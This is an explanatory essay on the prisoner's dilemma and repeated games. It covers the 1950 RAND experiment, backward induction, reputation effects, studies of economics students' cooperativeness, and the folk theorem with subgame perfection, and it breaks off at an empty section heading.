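# Cooperation in repeated games, the claim that selfishness pays, and whether ethical behaviour can emerge among agents

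## The prisoner's dilemma and what changes when it is repeated

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither does so than if both do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and story when he had to explain it to psychologists at Stanford.

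The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If neither confesses, the prosecutor has to settle for a minor firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the accomplice does, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

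Many other situations have the same structure. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, uses trade barriers as an example and treats the dilemma as the basic problem of cooperation. Two industrial countries would both gain if both dropped their tariffs, but each is better off keeping its own, whatever the other decides. Unlike the robbers, countries deal with each other year after year, and each can respond to what the other did before, which changes the analysis considerably.

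### One round

Game theorists call staying silent "cooperate" and confessing "defect", and they give the four possible payoffs standard names. T is the temptation, which a player gets by defecting alone. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. Axelrod's values for T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the table, the row player's points come first.

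| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs are in the order T > R > P > S, and twice the reward exceeds the sum of the temptation and the sucker's payoff (2R > T + S). The second condition matters only when the players meet more than once. It prevents them from escaping the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would give each player 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5 and would be better than steady cooperation.

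If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better either way, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do, or even know what Column wants. A move *strictly dominates* another if it does better against everything the opponent might do, so defection strictly dominates cooperation here. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

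Letting the players talk first helps surprisingly little. They can break a promise to cooperate without penalty, and a player who believes the other's promise gets 5 points instead of 3 by breaking their own. Letting Column see Row's move before choosing doesn't help either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry shows by working backwards from the end. Column will defect whatever Row does, because defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if Row has cooperated and 1 rather than 0 if Row has defected. Row can foresee this, and so defects to get 1 rather than 0.

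Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players cooperate, either can gain 2 points by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player can gain 1 point by switching. If both defect, a player who switches drops from 1 point to 0. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and this one is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

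### What the points measure

The theory does not assume that the players in the table are selfish, although the robbers in the story are thinking of their own sentences. The numbers represent how each player ranks the outcomes, all things considered. That ranking depends on whatever matters to the player, which might be money, winning or a sense of guilt, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry points out.

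The game theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unselfish people in the same dilemma. Two saints each want to feed starving children, one in Calcutta and the other in Bogota. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It will give most if they name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Naming one's own city is defection. If the Calcutta saint defects and her colleague cooperates, both have named Calcutta, which gets the largest donation. Each saint's payoffs fall in the order T, R, P, S.

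People can escape the dilemma if they care enough about the other player. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives the example of two farmers, Anil and Bala, who choose between a toxic pesticide and a gentler method of pest control. The monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so a self-interested Anil uses the pesticide whatever Bala does. If Anil cares enough about Bala's income, the gentler method becomes his dominant choice, even though the monetary payoffs stay the same.

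The standard table shows how much the players must care about each other to remove the dilemma. If each player values every point the other gets at a fraction *a* of a point of their own, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better once *a* passes two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so cooperating is better once *a* passes one quarter. Below one quarter, the players are still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they care about each other somewhat. Between one quarter and two thirds, each player's best move is the opposite of the other's, which makes it a different game. Above two thirds, the dilemma is gone.

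The proof that rational players defect in a single round is airtight because the payoffs are defined to cover everything the players care about, and this limits what anyone should conclude from it. Someone who, all things considered, would rather cooperate with a cooperator has different payoffs and is not playing this game. Axelrod builds the same point into his set-up, where the payoffs "already include" whatever regard each player has for the other. Experimenters can fix what subjects earn but not what they care about, so a subject who cooperates in a one-round game for money may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and wanted the other person to do well.

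### The same two players again

In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game many times, and each can react to earlier rounds. If both know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Players who reason this way can cooperate only if they don't know when the game will end.

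The usual measure of this is a *continuation probability*, δ (delta), which is the chance after each round that another follows. Because people tend to care less about later gains, δ can also stand for the weight a player gives the next round relative to this one, and the calculations are the same. With δ at 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. A point in every round is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10, so mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 30. The sizes of the payoffs matter in these sums, whereas only their order determines whether a strategy is dominant in a single round.

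A *strategy* in a repeated game is a complete plan that specifies a move for every possible history of play. In a two-round game, a player must choose an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round, which makes five binary choices and 32 strategies. Three very simple strategies are central to the literature. An *unconditional defector* defects every time. *Tit-for-tat*, which won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both *nice* in Axelrod's technical sense, meaning that they are never the first to defect.

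Axelrod also rules out most of the ways real people would get out of the problem. His players cannot make binding threats or promises, learn the other's move in advance, leave, or alter the other's payoffs. They have only the record of their past moves to go on. Five rounds under these rules go as follows, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | Tit-for-tat v. unconditional defector | Tit-for-tat v. tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat v. tit-for-tat, with one slip |
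|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D: 0, 5 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, C: 3, 3 |
| 2 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 3, 3 | D (slip), C: 5, 0 |
| 3 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, D: 0, 5 |
| 4 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 3, 3 | D, C: 5, 0 |
| 5 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, D: 0, 5 |
| **Total** | **4, 9** | **15, 15** | **13, 13** |

Against the defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round and ties the rest, so it finishes behind, 4 to 9. But the defector's 9 is well below the 15 that a second tit-for-tat player earns from the same partner. The gap depends on how long the game is likely to last. With δ at 0.9, always defecting against tit-for-tat is worth 5 for the first round and 9 for all the rest, 14 in total, while cooperating throughout is worth 30. With δ at 0.25, defecting is worth more, about 5.3 against 4 for cooperating, because a player who will probably never meet the partner again has little to gain from cooperating.

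The last column of the table adds *noise*, a small chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. Game theorists also call this a "trembling hand", a phrase that goes back to Reinhard Selten's work in the 1970s. After one slip in round 2, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round until another slip breaks the pattern. Two grim trigger players do worse. After the same slip, the injured player defects from round 3 and the other from round 4, so they never return to cooperation and finish with 10 points each. Without noise, the two strategies are indistinguishable in all of these pairings.

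### Two claims, three questions

People who know a little game theory tend to think it proves either that selfishness is the best policy, based on the dominance argument, or that niceness pays, based on tit-for-tat's tournament wins. The essay *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, for instance, credits Axelrod with recommending the strategy as "a method for how we should live our lives".

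Neither claim survives in its bluntest form. The dominance argument covers a single round, and it concerns payoffs, which need not be selfish. As for tit-for-tat, the idea that it must be the optimal strategy is a "widespread myth", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Axelrod himself proves otherwise in his opening chapter. If the future matters enough, he shows, no strategy is best regardless of the opponent. Against an unconditional defector the best reply is to defect throughout, which over five rounds scores 5 to tit-for-tat's 4. Against grim trigger the best reply is never to defect, provided the game is likely to go on long enough. No single plan can do both, because the opening move already has to differ. (Against someone who cooperates come what may, tit-for-tat collects 15 points in five rounds and an unconditional defector collects 25.)

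Both claims have more careful versions that deserve a proper test. The first is that players who care only about themselves will do best by exploiting others, even in lasting relationships. The second is that such players will do best by never defecting first and by responding in kind, at least against the kinds of opponent they are likely to meet. Testing either claim requires separating three questions that popular accounts usually treat as one.

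Cooperation is an equilibrium if no player could gain by changing strategy alone, which can be calculated from the payoffs and δ. Two tit-for-tat players meet this condition when the future is long enough. Two unconditional defectors meet it however long the future is, because a player who alone switches to tit-for-tat loses a point in the first round and never regains it.

When a game has several equilibria, the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that something must lead them all to expect the same one. This might be reasoning, shared experience, trial and error, or natural selection. These processes could well lead to different equilibria, and only evidence about actual people, animals or programs can settle which ones.

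"Cooperation" in the table is only the name of a move, and choosing it need not be ethical. Axelrod applies the term even to bacteria, which respond to one another without a brain or a conscience, and a person may cooperate only out of fear of retaliation. The move can also harm people outside the game. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four firms agree to restrict their output and keep prices high. Any one of them could profit for a while by selling more than its quota, but the others would undercut it until cheating no longer paid. Reciprocity over a long relationship sustains cooperation among the firms, while their customers pay higher prices.

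## The claim that selfishness is rational, and the hundred-round game at RAND in 1950

In January 1950, before the prisoner's dilemma had a name, Flood and Dresher had two men play it a hundred times in a row for pennies. The players were Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and John Williams, a mathematician at RAND. They could not talk during the game, but each logged comments on every move. Flood and Dresher wanted a demanding test of the Nash equilibrium, so they chose a game in which equilibrium play earns much less than cooperation (Roth, 1993, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*).

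The table gives the payoffs in cents, Alchian's first, and the number of rounds with each outcome. The payoffs and final earnings come from Roth. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. The round counts in the table are the only ones that fit both those figures and the earnings.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
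|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 (60 rounds) | −1, 2 (8 rounds) |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 (18 rounds) | 0, ½ (14 rounds) |

If both had defected in every round, as the equilibrium requires, Alchian would have made nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had cooperated in every round, Alchian would have made 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian actually made 40 cents and Williams 65, more than at the equilibrium but less than with full cooperation.

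Williams tried to cooperate almost from the start, and Alchian began cooperating after about ten rounds. From then on they quarrelled about shares. Alchian earned half a cent less than Williams in every round of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so he could catch up only by defecting while Williams cooperated. If he had done that in every fifth round and Williams had tolerated it, each would have finished with 60 cents. Instead, Williams retaliated on the next move and called Alchian a "stinker" and a "shady character" in his log. Alchian wrote, "He won't share." Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fairness vs Goodness*, a blog post about the two logs, sides with Williams because steady cooperation produces the largest total. But Alchian evidently saw his defections as a claim to a fair share, so it is hard to judge whether a move was ethical just from whether it is labelled cooperation or defection.

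### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people tend not to play Nash equilibria, and that a split-the-difference principle predicts their behaviour better. In his published account, *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood also suggested that people start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. John Nash disagreed with Flood and Dresher's reading, and they printed his comment in their report.

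Nash objected that Alchian and Williams had played "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate ones. He agreed that permanent defection was still the only exact equilibrium, but said that if both played what is now called grim trigger, they would be "very nearly at equilibrium".

With the RAND payoffs, a pair of grim trigger strategies is nearly an equilibrium. A player facing grim trigger does best by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. That would raise Alchian's earnings from 50 cents to 50½ and Williams's from 100 to 101, a gain of one per cent for each. Nash added that the pair would be an exact equilibrium if the game had no definite last round.

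Nash expected real players to behave roughly as they would in a game with no fixed end, apart from "a little flurry of aggressiveness" at the end. That is close to what happened. Alchian and Williams both cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. Nash was surprised that they had not cooperated more. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. He recommended testing the equilibrium of the single game by rotating the partners and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over.

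Flood and Dresher welcomed the comment but did not change their interpretation. Nash seems to have been right about the design, since players cannot treat a round as isolated when their partner will respond to it in the next. But his defence is also a partial concession, because if players in a hundred-round game behave as though it had no fixed end, the game's exact equilibrium is a poor guide to their conduct. One pair of subjects could hardly settle this. Roth reports that experimenters have since found the same in-between outcome many times, although some early follow-ups found little cooperation. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed the discrepancy to differences in technique.

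### Reasoning back from the last round

The argument for defecting in every round is called *backward induction* because it starts from a known last round and works back. In round 100 both players defect, whatever has happened before. Their choices in round 99 therefore cannot affect round 100, so they treat round 99 as a single dilemma and defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and to a game of any known length.

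Each step backwards requires the players to assume more about each other. In round 100 a player needs only to see which move pays more. In round 99 the player must also expect the other to see this in round 100. In round 98 the player must expect the other to expect it, and by round 1 there are 99 layers of expectation. The usual way to guarantee all of them is to assume that the players' rationality is *common knowledge*, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Nash doubted that anyone could reason properly through a hundred steps. He compared the argument to the hangman's paradox, in which a condemned man rules out each day of the week, starting from the last, concludes that his execution cannot surprise him, and is then surprised by it.

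Backward induction is also weaker than the dominance argument for a single round, because permanent defection is not the best reply to every opponent. With the standard payoffs, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat scores 5 + 99 = 104 points in a hundred rounds, while one who cooperates 99 times and then defects scores 297 + 5 = 302. An entirely selfish player who expected tit-for-tat would therefore cooperate for almost the whole game.

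### What a small doubt does

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) turned this observation into a theorem in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They called the defection result "disturbing" given the many experiments in which people cooperated for a while and earned more by doing so. They kept the known last round and the self-interested players, and changed only what one player, Column, believes about the other, Row. Column now thinks there is a small chance that Row can play only tit-for-tat.

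Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, and a hundred rounds remain. Column could cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. If Row is a tit-for-tat player, this earns Column 2 points a round more than mutual defection, or 200 points over the game. If not, Column loses one point in the round when Row first defects. The expected gain is at least 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 1, or about 19 points, so the gamble is well worth taking.

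Suppose Row is in fact an ordinary self-interested player. If Row defects without provocation, Column learns that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, so backward induction applies again and both defect for the rest of the game. Row gains 2 points in one round but loses 2 points in each of many later rounds. Row therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat until so few rounds are left that the reputation is no longer worth keeping.

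Kreps and his co-authors prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs and a doubt of one in ten, their formula rules out defection while more than 63 rounds remain, provided the players are in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium would improve on for both of them. They would then cooperate for at least the first 37 rounds out of a hundred, or the first 937 out of a thousand. Kreps and his colleagues acknowledge that the formula is very cautious. Even if Column were certain of facing tit-for-tat, the formula would still allow defection in the last nine rounds, although Column would defect only in the last.

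Cooperation can arise even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, as long as this is not common knowledge. If Row is not sure that Column knows, Row will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column will play along because it benefits from doing so. Similarly, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

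Not all doubts about the other player make cooperation rational. If only one player might enjoy mutual cooperation, and so have different payoffs in each round, both still defect throughout. If each player suspects this of the other, cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium without it. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can be rational in a game with a known end, not that it always is. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat version and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. That version fits the last eighteen rounds at RAND better than the middle of the game, where the defections were mostly about money that Alchian thought he was owed.

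### How the selfishness claim goes wrong

People make the claim in earnest. Stanford University's page on the experiment describes mutual defection in round 100 as what "game theory advocates". Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, imagine economists defending their teaching as "the unpleasant truth that self-interest dictates defection", but think this defence may well be mistaken. Matt Ridley writes in *The Origins of Virtue* that in the prisoner's dilemma, and in a related puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter, "true logic leads you into collective disaster".

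In Hofstadter's puzzle, twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000. If anybody presses, those who pressed get $100 and the rest get nothing. In Ridley's account, very clever people see that someone might press, see that others will realise this too, and press first. But the puzzle is not a prisoner's dilemma, because pressing is not always the better choice. If the other nineteen hold off, holding off earns ten times as much as pressing, so "nobody presses" is a Nash equilibrium. "Everybody presses" is also one. Holding off earns more on average if the chance that all the others will hold off is above one in ten. Logic alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the group reaches, and a group ends up in the worse one because its members mistrust each other.

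The most common mistake about the prisoner's dilemma is to apply a result about one round to dealings in general. Backward induction extends the result to many rounds only if the players know which round is the last and have no doubts about each other's reasoning, and few friendships, trades or treaties meet those conditions.

Another mistake is to read the payoffs as selfish interests. The prison story encourages this because the numbers in the table look like years in jail. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint and adds that most people would not feel very good about getting a friend locked up. The RAND game has the same problem. Its payoffs were in cents, but Alchian also cared how many cents Williams was getting, so the table may not describe the game Alchian thought he was playing.

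Economists and philosophers disagree about what follows from this. The game theorist Ken Binmore treats payoffs as a summary of what a player would choose, which makes the single-round result close to a tautology. Amartya Sen, in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", objected to combining a person's interests, welfare and choices into a single ranking. He argued that people sometimes act from "commitment", choosing something they believe will leave them worse off than an alternative would. On his view, a person can understand the dilemma, prefer the outcome of defecting, and still decline to defect. Binmore and Sen would describe that person very differently, but neither position supports the claim that selfishness is rational. Binmore secures the proof by removing any reference to selfishness, and Sen denies that the ranking settles what a reasonable person will do.

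An equilibrium can be a poor outcome, though people also tend to hear the word as praise. At RAND, the two men would have earned 50 cents between them at equilibrium, a third of what they could have had. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. On Stanford University's page, the answer to whether both players should always defect is "Clearly not", because both gain more if both cooperate. They do, but the whole difficulty is that this gives neither player a reason to cooperate alone.

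The narrower claim that defection pays in a single anonymous round is correct, provided the payoffs reflect only self-interest. Frank, Gilovich and Regan ran such a game for money. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $3 while the partner got nothing. Defecting therefore earned a dollar more whatever the partner did. They argue that selfishness may still be self-defeating outside the laboratory, because cooperators who can recognise one another and choose their partners will earn more than defectors. That seems plausible, but it requires giving up the anonymity and random pairing under which defection was sure to pay.

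### Whether learning the theory changes people

Frank and colleagues ran the game to find out whether students who learn the self-interest model begin to act on it. Their subjects met in groups of three and talked for a while, then each chose in private how to play a single game against each of the other two. The experimenters added a random sum to every payment so that nobody could work out what a partner had done.

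Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent. Men defected more often than women, and economics classes have more men, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for sex, year of study and the version of the experiment. The gap almost vanished when students could promise each other beforehand to cooperate, with economics majors defecting 28.6 per cent of the time and other students 25.9 per cent. Nothing enforced those promises, so a purely selfish player should have ignored them.

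The economists might simply have expected their partners to defect more often. To check, the researchers asked other students what they would do if they were certain their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an economics course, 18 (58 per cent) said they would defect, compared with 34 per cent of students outside economics. If those answers are sincere, most of the students outside economics would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, so their preferences did not form a prisoner's dilemma even though the dollar amounts did.

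Less cooperative people may choose economics in the first place, so these differences don't show that the teaching was responsible. Frank and his co-authors offered two pieces of evidence that it was. Among students who could not make promises, those outside economics defected 53.7 per cent of the time in their first two years of college and 40.2 per cent in their last two, while the rate for economics majors fell only from 73.7 to 70.0 per cent. They also asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost $100 or report a billing error in their favour. Answers moved furthest towards dishonesty in an economics class whose lecturer dwelt on the prisoner's dilemma, less in a second economics class, and least in an astronomy class. They called the evidence on causes "clearly less compelling" than the evidence that the groups differ.

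Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, doubted that games and questionnaires reveal how people behave, since a student who admits to selfishness may only be more candid. They left 64 stamped, unsealed envelopes, each holding $10 in cash, in classrooms at George Washington University. Students returned 18 of the 32 left before economics classes (56 per cent) and 10 of the 32 left before other classes (31 per cent). One envelope from the second group came back empty. The sample was small, and the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Yezer and colleagues also repeated the honesty survey and found no clear change over the term in any class.

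Studies that follow students over time can better separate the effects of teaching from those of selection. In Switzerland, Frey and Meier (2003) used real donations to funds for needy students and attributed the lower giving they found among economics students to the kind of people who enrol. In Grant's summary of data on more than 28,000 Swiss students, 62 per cent of economics students donated overall, compared with 69 per cent of other students. Before their first lecture, the shares were 71 and 75 per cent. The gap was therefore four points before any teaching and seven points overall, so the courses may also have had an effect.

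*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a more direct comparison at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Researchers had 207 students play games with real money before and after a semester. Some were taking one of four intermediate microeconomics courses, where the self-interest model is most prominent, and the others were taking nutrition. The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, but the two groups changed by similar amounts. The published paper, *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024), reports no discernible effect on self-interest, whatever the course content.

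A semester may be too short to show an effect, though. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) followed more than 900 students through a bachelor's programme in business and economics, and found that they became less prosocial than a comparable control group, especially the younger students. The economics part of the programme may not be the cause. When Laméris, Méon and van Prooijen surveyed first-year students in separate business and economics degrees, the business students' values and beliefs shifted within the year and the economics students' did not. The evidence that economics students differ on arrival is fairly good, but the evidence that economics teaching widens the difference is mixed. Hardly any of this research separates the effect of game theory from that of the rest of the syllabus. The honesty survey came closest, and its apparent effect did not reappear when Yezer and his co-authors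 repeated it.

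## The folk theorem: what repeated play makes possible

Nash told Flood and Dresher that two grim trigger players would be exactly in equilibrium if their game had no definite last round. That is a special case of the *folk theorem*, which covers every repeated game. It identifies the average payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium when they give enough weight to the future. These include the payoffs from steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also many less attractive ones.

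The theorem got its name because game theorists commonly discussed it in the 1950s and nobody had a clear claim to it. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics describes it as a conjecture at that stage and credits the precise statement and proof to Robert Aumann, who published them in 1959 and shared the prize. But Binmore, in a 1998 review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, says several authors had already proved it in the early 1950s. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a partial version for players who care somewhat less about later rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a much more general one.

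### The theorem

The theorem covers payoffs that meet two conditions. They must be *feasible*, meaning that some mix of the outcomes in the table produces them on average. They must also give each player more than that player's *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1, and an opponent who always defects can prevent the player from getting more.

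Formally, let *m*ᵢ be player *i*'s minimax payoff, and take any feasible payoffs *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ with *v*ᵢ > *m*ᵢ for every player. There is then some δ₀ below 1 such that, for every δ above δ₀, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player *i* averages *v*ᵢ. (The average is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so 3 points in every round average 3. If the players have no shared random signal, such as a coin toss that everyone can see, they may only be able to get very close to the target.)

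In the proof, the players follow a sequence of moves that produces the target averages. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for ever. The offender gains once but loses *v*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ in every later round, and the loss is larger than the gain if δ is close enough to 1. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, because the player could do better by choosing the best reply in every round.

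With the standard payoffs, the players can sustain any pair of averages inside a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). The game can end, as long as the players never know which round is the last.

### How much the future has to matter

The theorem guarantees that some δ is high enough, and for particular strategies it is easy to find out which. Against grim trigger, a player who cooperates throughout gets 3/(1 − δ). One who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

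3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the one-time gain from defecting divided by the difference between the temptation and punishment payoffs. No other strategy can sustain steady cooperation at a lower δ, because permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game.

With these payoffs, tit-for-tat requires more patience than grim trigger. A player who defects for ever gets the same payoffs against either strategy, but tit-for-tat also allows a player to defect once and then return to cooperation. That yields 5 and then 0, where steady cooperation yields 3 and 3. The single defection gives no advantage if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3, or (T − R)/(R − S) in general. A δ of 0.55 is enough to deter a player from defecting two or more times before returning. The extra patience required depends on the payoffs. *Repeated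 Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of Northwestern University course notes, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which make the thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat both 1/2.

The same notes describe a compromise in which both players defect for a fixed number of rounds after any defection and then resume cooperating. Its thresholds happen to be the same with either set of payoffs.

| Response to a defection | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Average length of game at that δ |
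|---|---|---|
| Defect for ever (grim trigger) | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| Both defect for three rounds | 0.544 | 2.2 rounds |
| Both defect for two rounds | 0.618 | 2.6 rounds |
| Copy the last move (tit-for-tat) | 0.667 | 3 rounds |

A single round of mutual defection would never be enough, since the offender gains 2 points and loses only 2 later. Tit-for-tat can work with one round of retaliation because the offender has to cooperate during it and gets 0 instead of 1.

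These thresholds are low, and people can sometimes turn a single exchange into a repeated one. Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 prize with Aumann, suggested in 1956 that two parties could divide one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each always has something to lose by cheating. The Nobel Prize paper gives the example of the black hamlet, a reef fish that carries both eggs and sperm. Eggs take more resources to produce, so if a fish laid all its eggs at once, its partner might fertilise them and leave. Instead, the two fish lay a few eggs at a time and take turns fertilising them. Later work has confirmed that contributing in stages can increase cooperation, although it achieves the full benefit only under strong extra assumptions.

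### Whether anyone would carry out the threats

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out, as long as nobody has to. Selten proposed a stricter test to exclude such threats. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the players' strategies still form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies.

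Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating with δ at 0.9, and Column defects by mistake. If Row retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, and Row's payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on are worth about 26.3. If Row overlooks the mistake, both go back to cooperating and Row's 3 points a round are worth 30, so Row does better not to retaliate. Retaliating is worthwhile only if δ is at most 2/3, but the threat to retaliate deters deliberate defection only if δ is at least 2/3. Even when δ is exactly 2/3, tit-for-tat fails once both players have defected, because it would keep them defecting for ever, which is worth 3 points to each, while a player who cooperated once would get 6.

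Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) prove in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit-for-tat by both players is subgame perfect only if T + S = R + P and δ takes one particular value. Northwestern's payoffs meet these conditions when δ is 1/2, but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 cannot meet them for any δ.

A tit-for-tat player ignores their own past moves. If Row has just cooperated, Column will cooperate next, whether or not Column has just defected. Row therefore faces the same future in both cases, yet tit-for-tat requires Row to cooperate if Column cooperated and retaliate if Column defected. Both can be best replies only if they happen to be worth the same to Row. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to every pair of strategies in which at least one player ignores their own past moves. The only such pair that remains subgame perfect over a range of δ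 is permanent defection by both. Two rational players who knew each other to be rational would therefore have reason to doubt a tit-for-tat player's threat to retaliate, although tit-for-tat can still score well against a mixture of opponents.

Grim trigger needs only a small change to be subgame perfect. As usually defined, it responds only to the other player's defections, so a player who has just defected by mistake would cooperate in the next round against a partner who is certain to defect. If both players defect for ever after a defection by either, the pair of strategies is subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 1/2. Neither player gains by abandoning the punishment, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round. Friedman's theorem also uses a single-round equilibrium as a permanent punishment, so it covers only payoffs that are better for everyone than those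 of some single-round equilibrium.

Punishment is harder to arrange when it hurts the punisher. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) gives an example with two players, Rowena and Colin. In each round Rowena either divides evenly, so that both get 10, or divides greedily, taking 100 and leaving Colin 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to cancel the division, in which case both get nothing. Colin can threaten to cancel every later division if Rowena is greedy once, and this deters her if δ is at least 0.9. But if she is greedy anyway and he carries out the threat, he loses a point in every round and gains nothing.

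Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, found a way around this in 1976. Colin cancels only until Rowena's greed has become unprofitable. If he doesn't cancel, Rowena punishes him by dividing greedily, and if she doesn't do that, he punishes her, and so on. Aumann thinks this kind of reasoning holds much of society together. A driver doesn't offer a policeman a bribe because he fears the policeman will report it. The policeman refuses bribes because he fears the driver will report him, and the driver would do so to avoid getting into trouble for keeping quiet.

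This chain works for players who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin show that it can fail when players do discount the future, because each punishment may have to be harsher than the one it enforces, and punishments far in the future count for little. For two players, they found a simpler scheme that always works if δ is high enough. After any offence, both players hold each other to the minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, and they restart the count if either stops early.

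With three or more players, the theorem can fail. In one example, three players each choose between two options, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they then get 0 as well. Because all three always get the same payoff, the group cannot compensate the punishers later without compensating the offender too. No subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are. The full theorem holds if the payoffs are varied enough for the group to reward the punishers without rewarding the offender.

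### Too many equilibria

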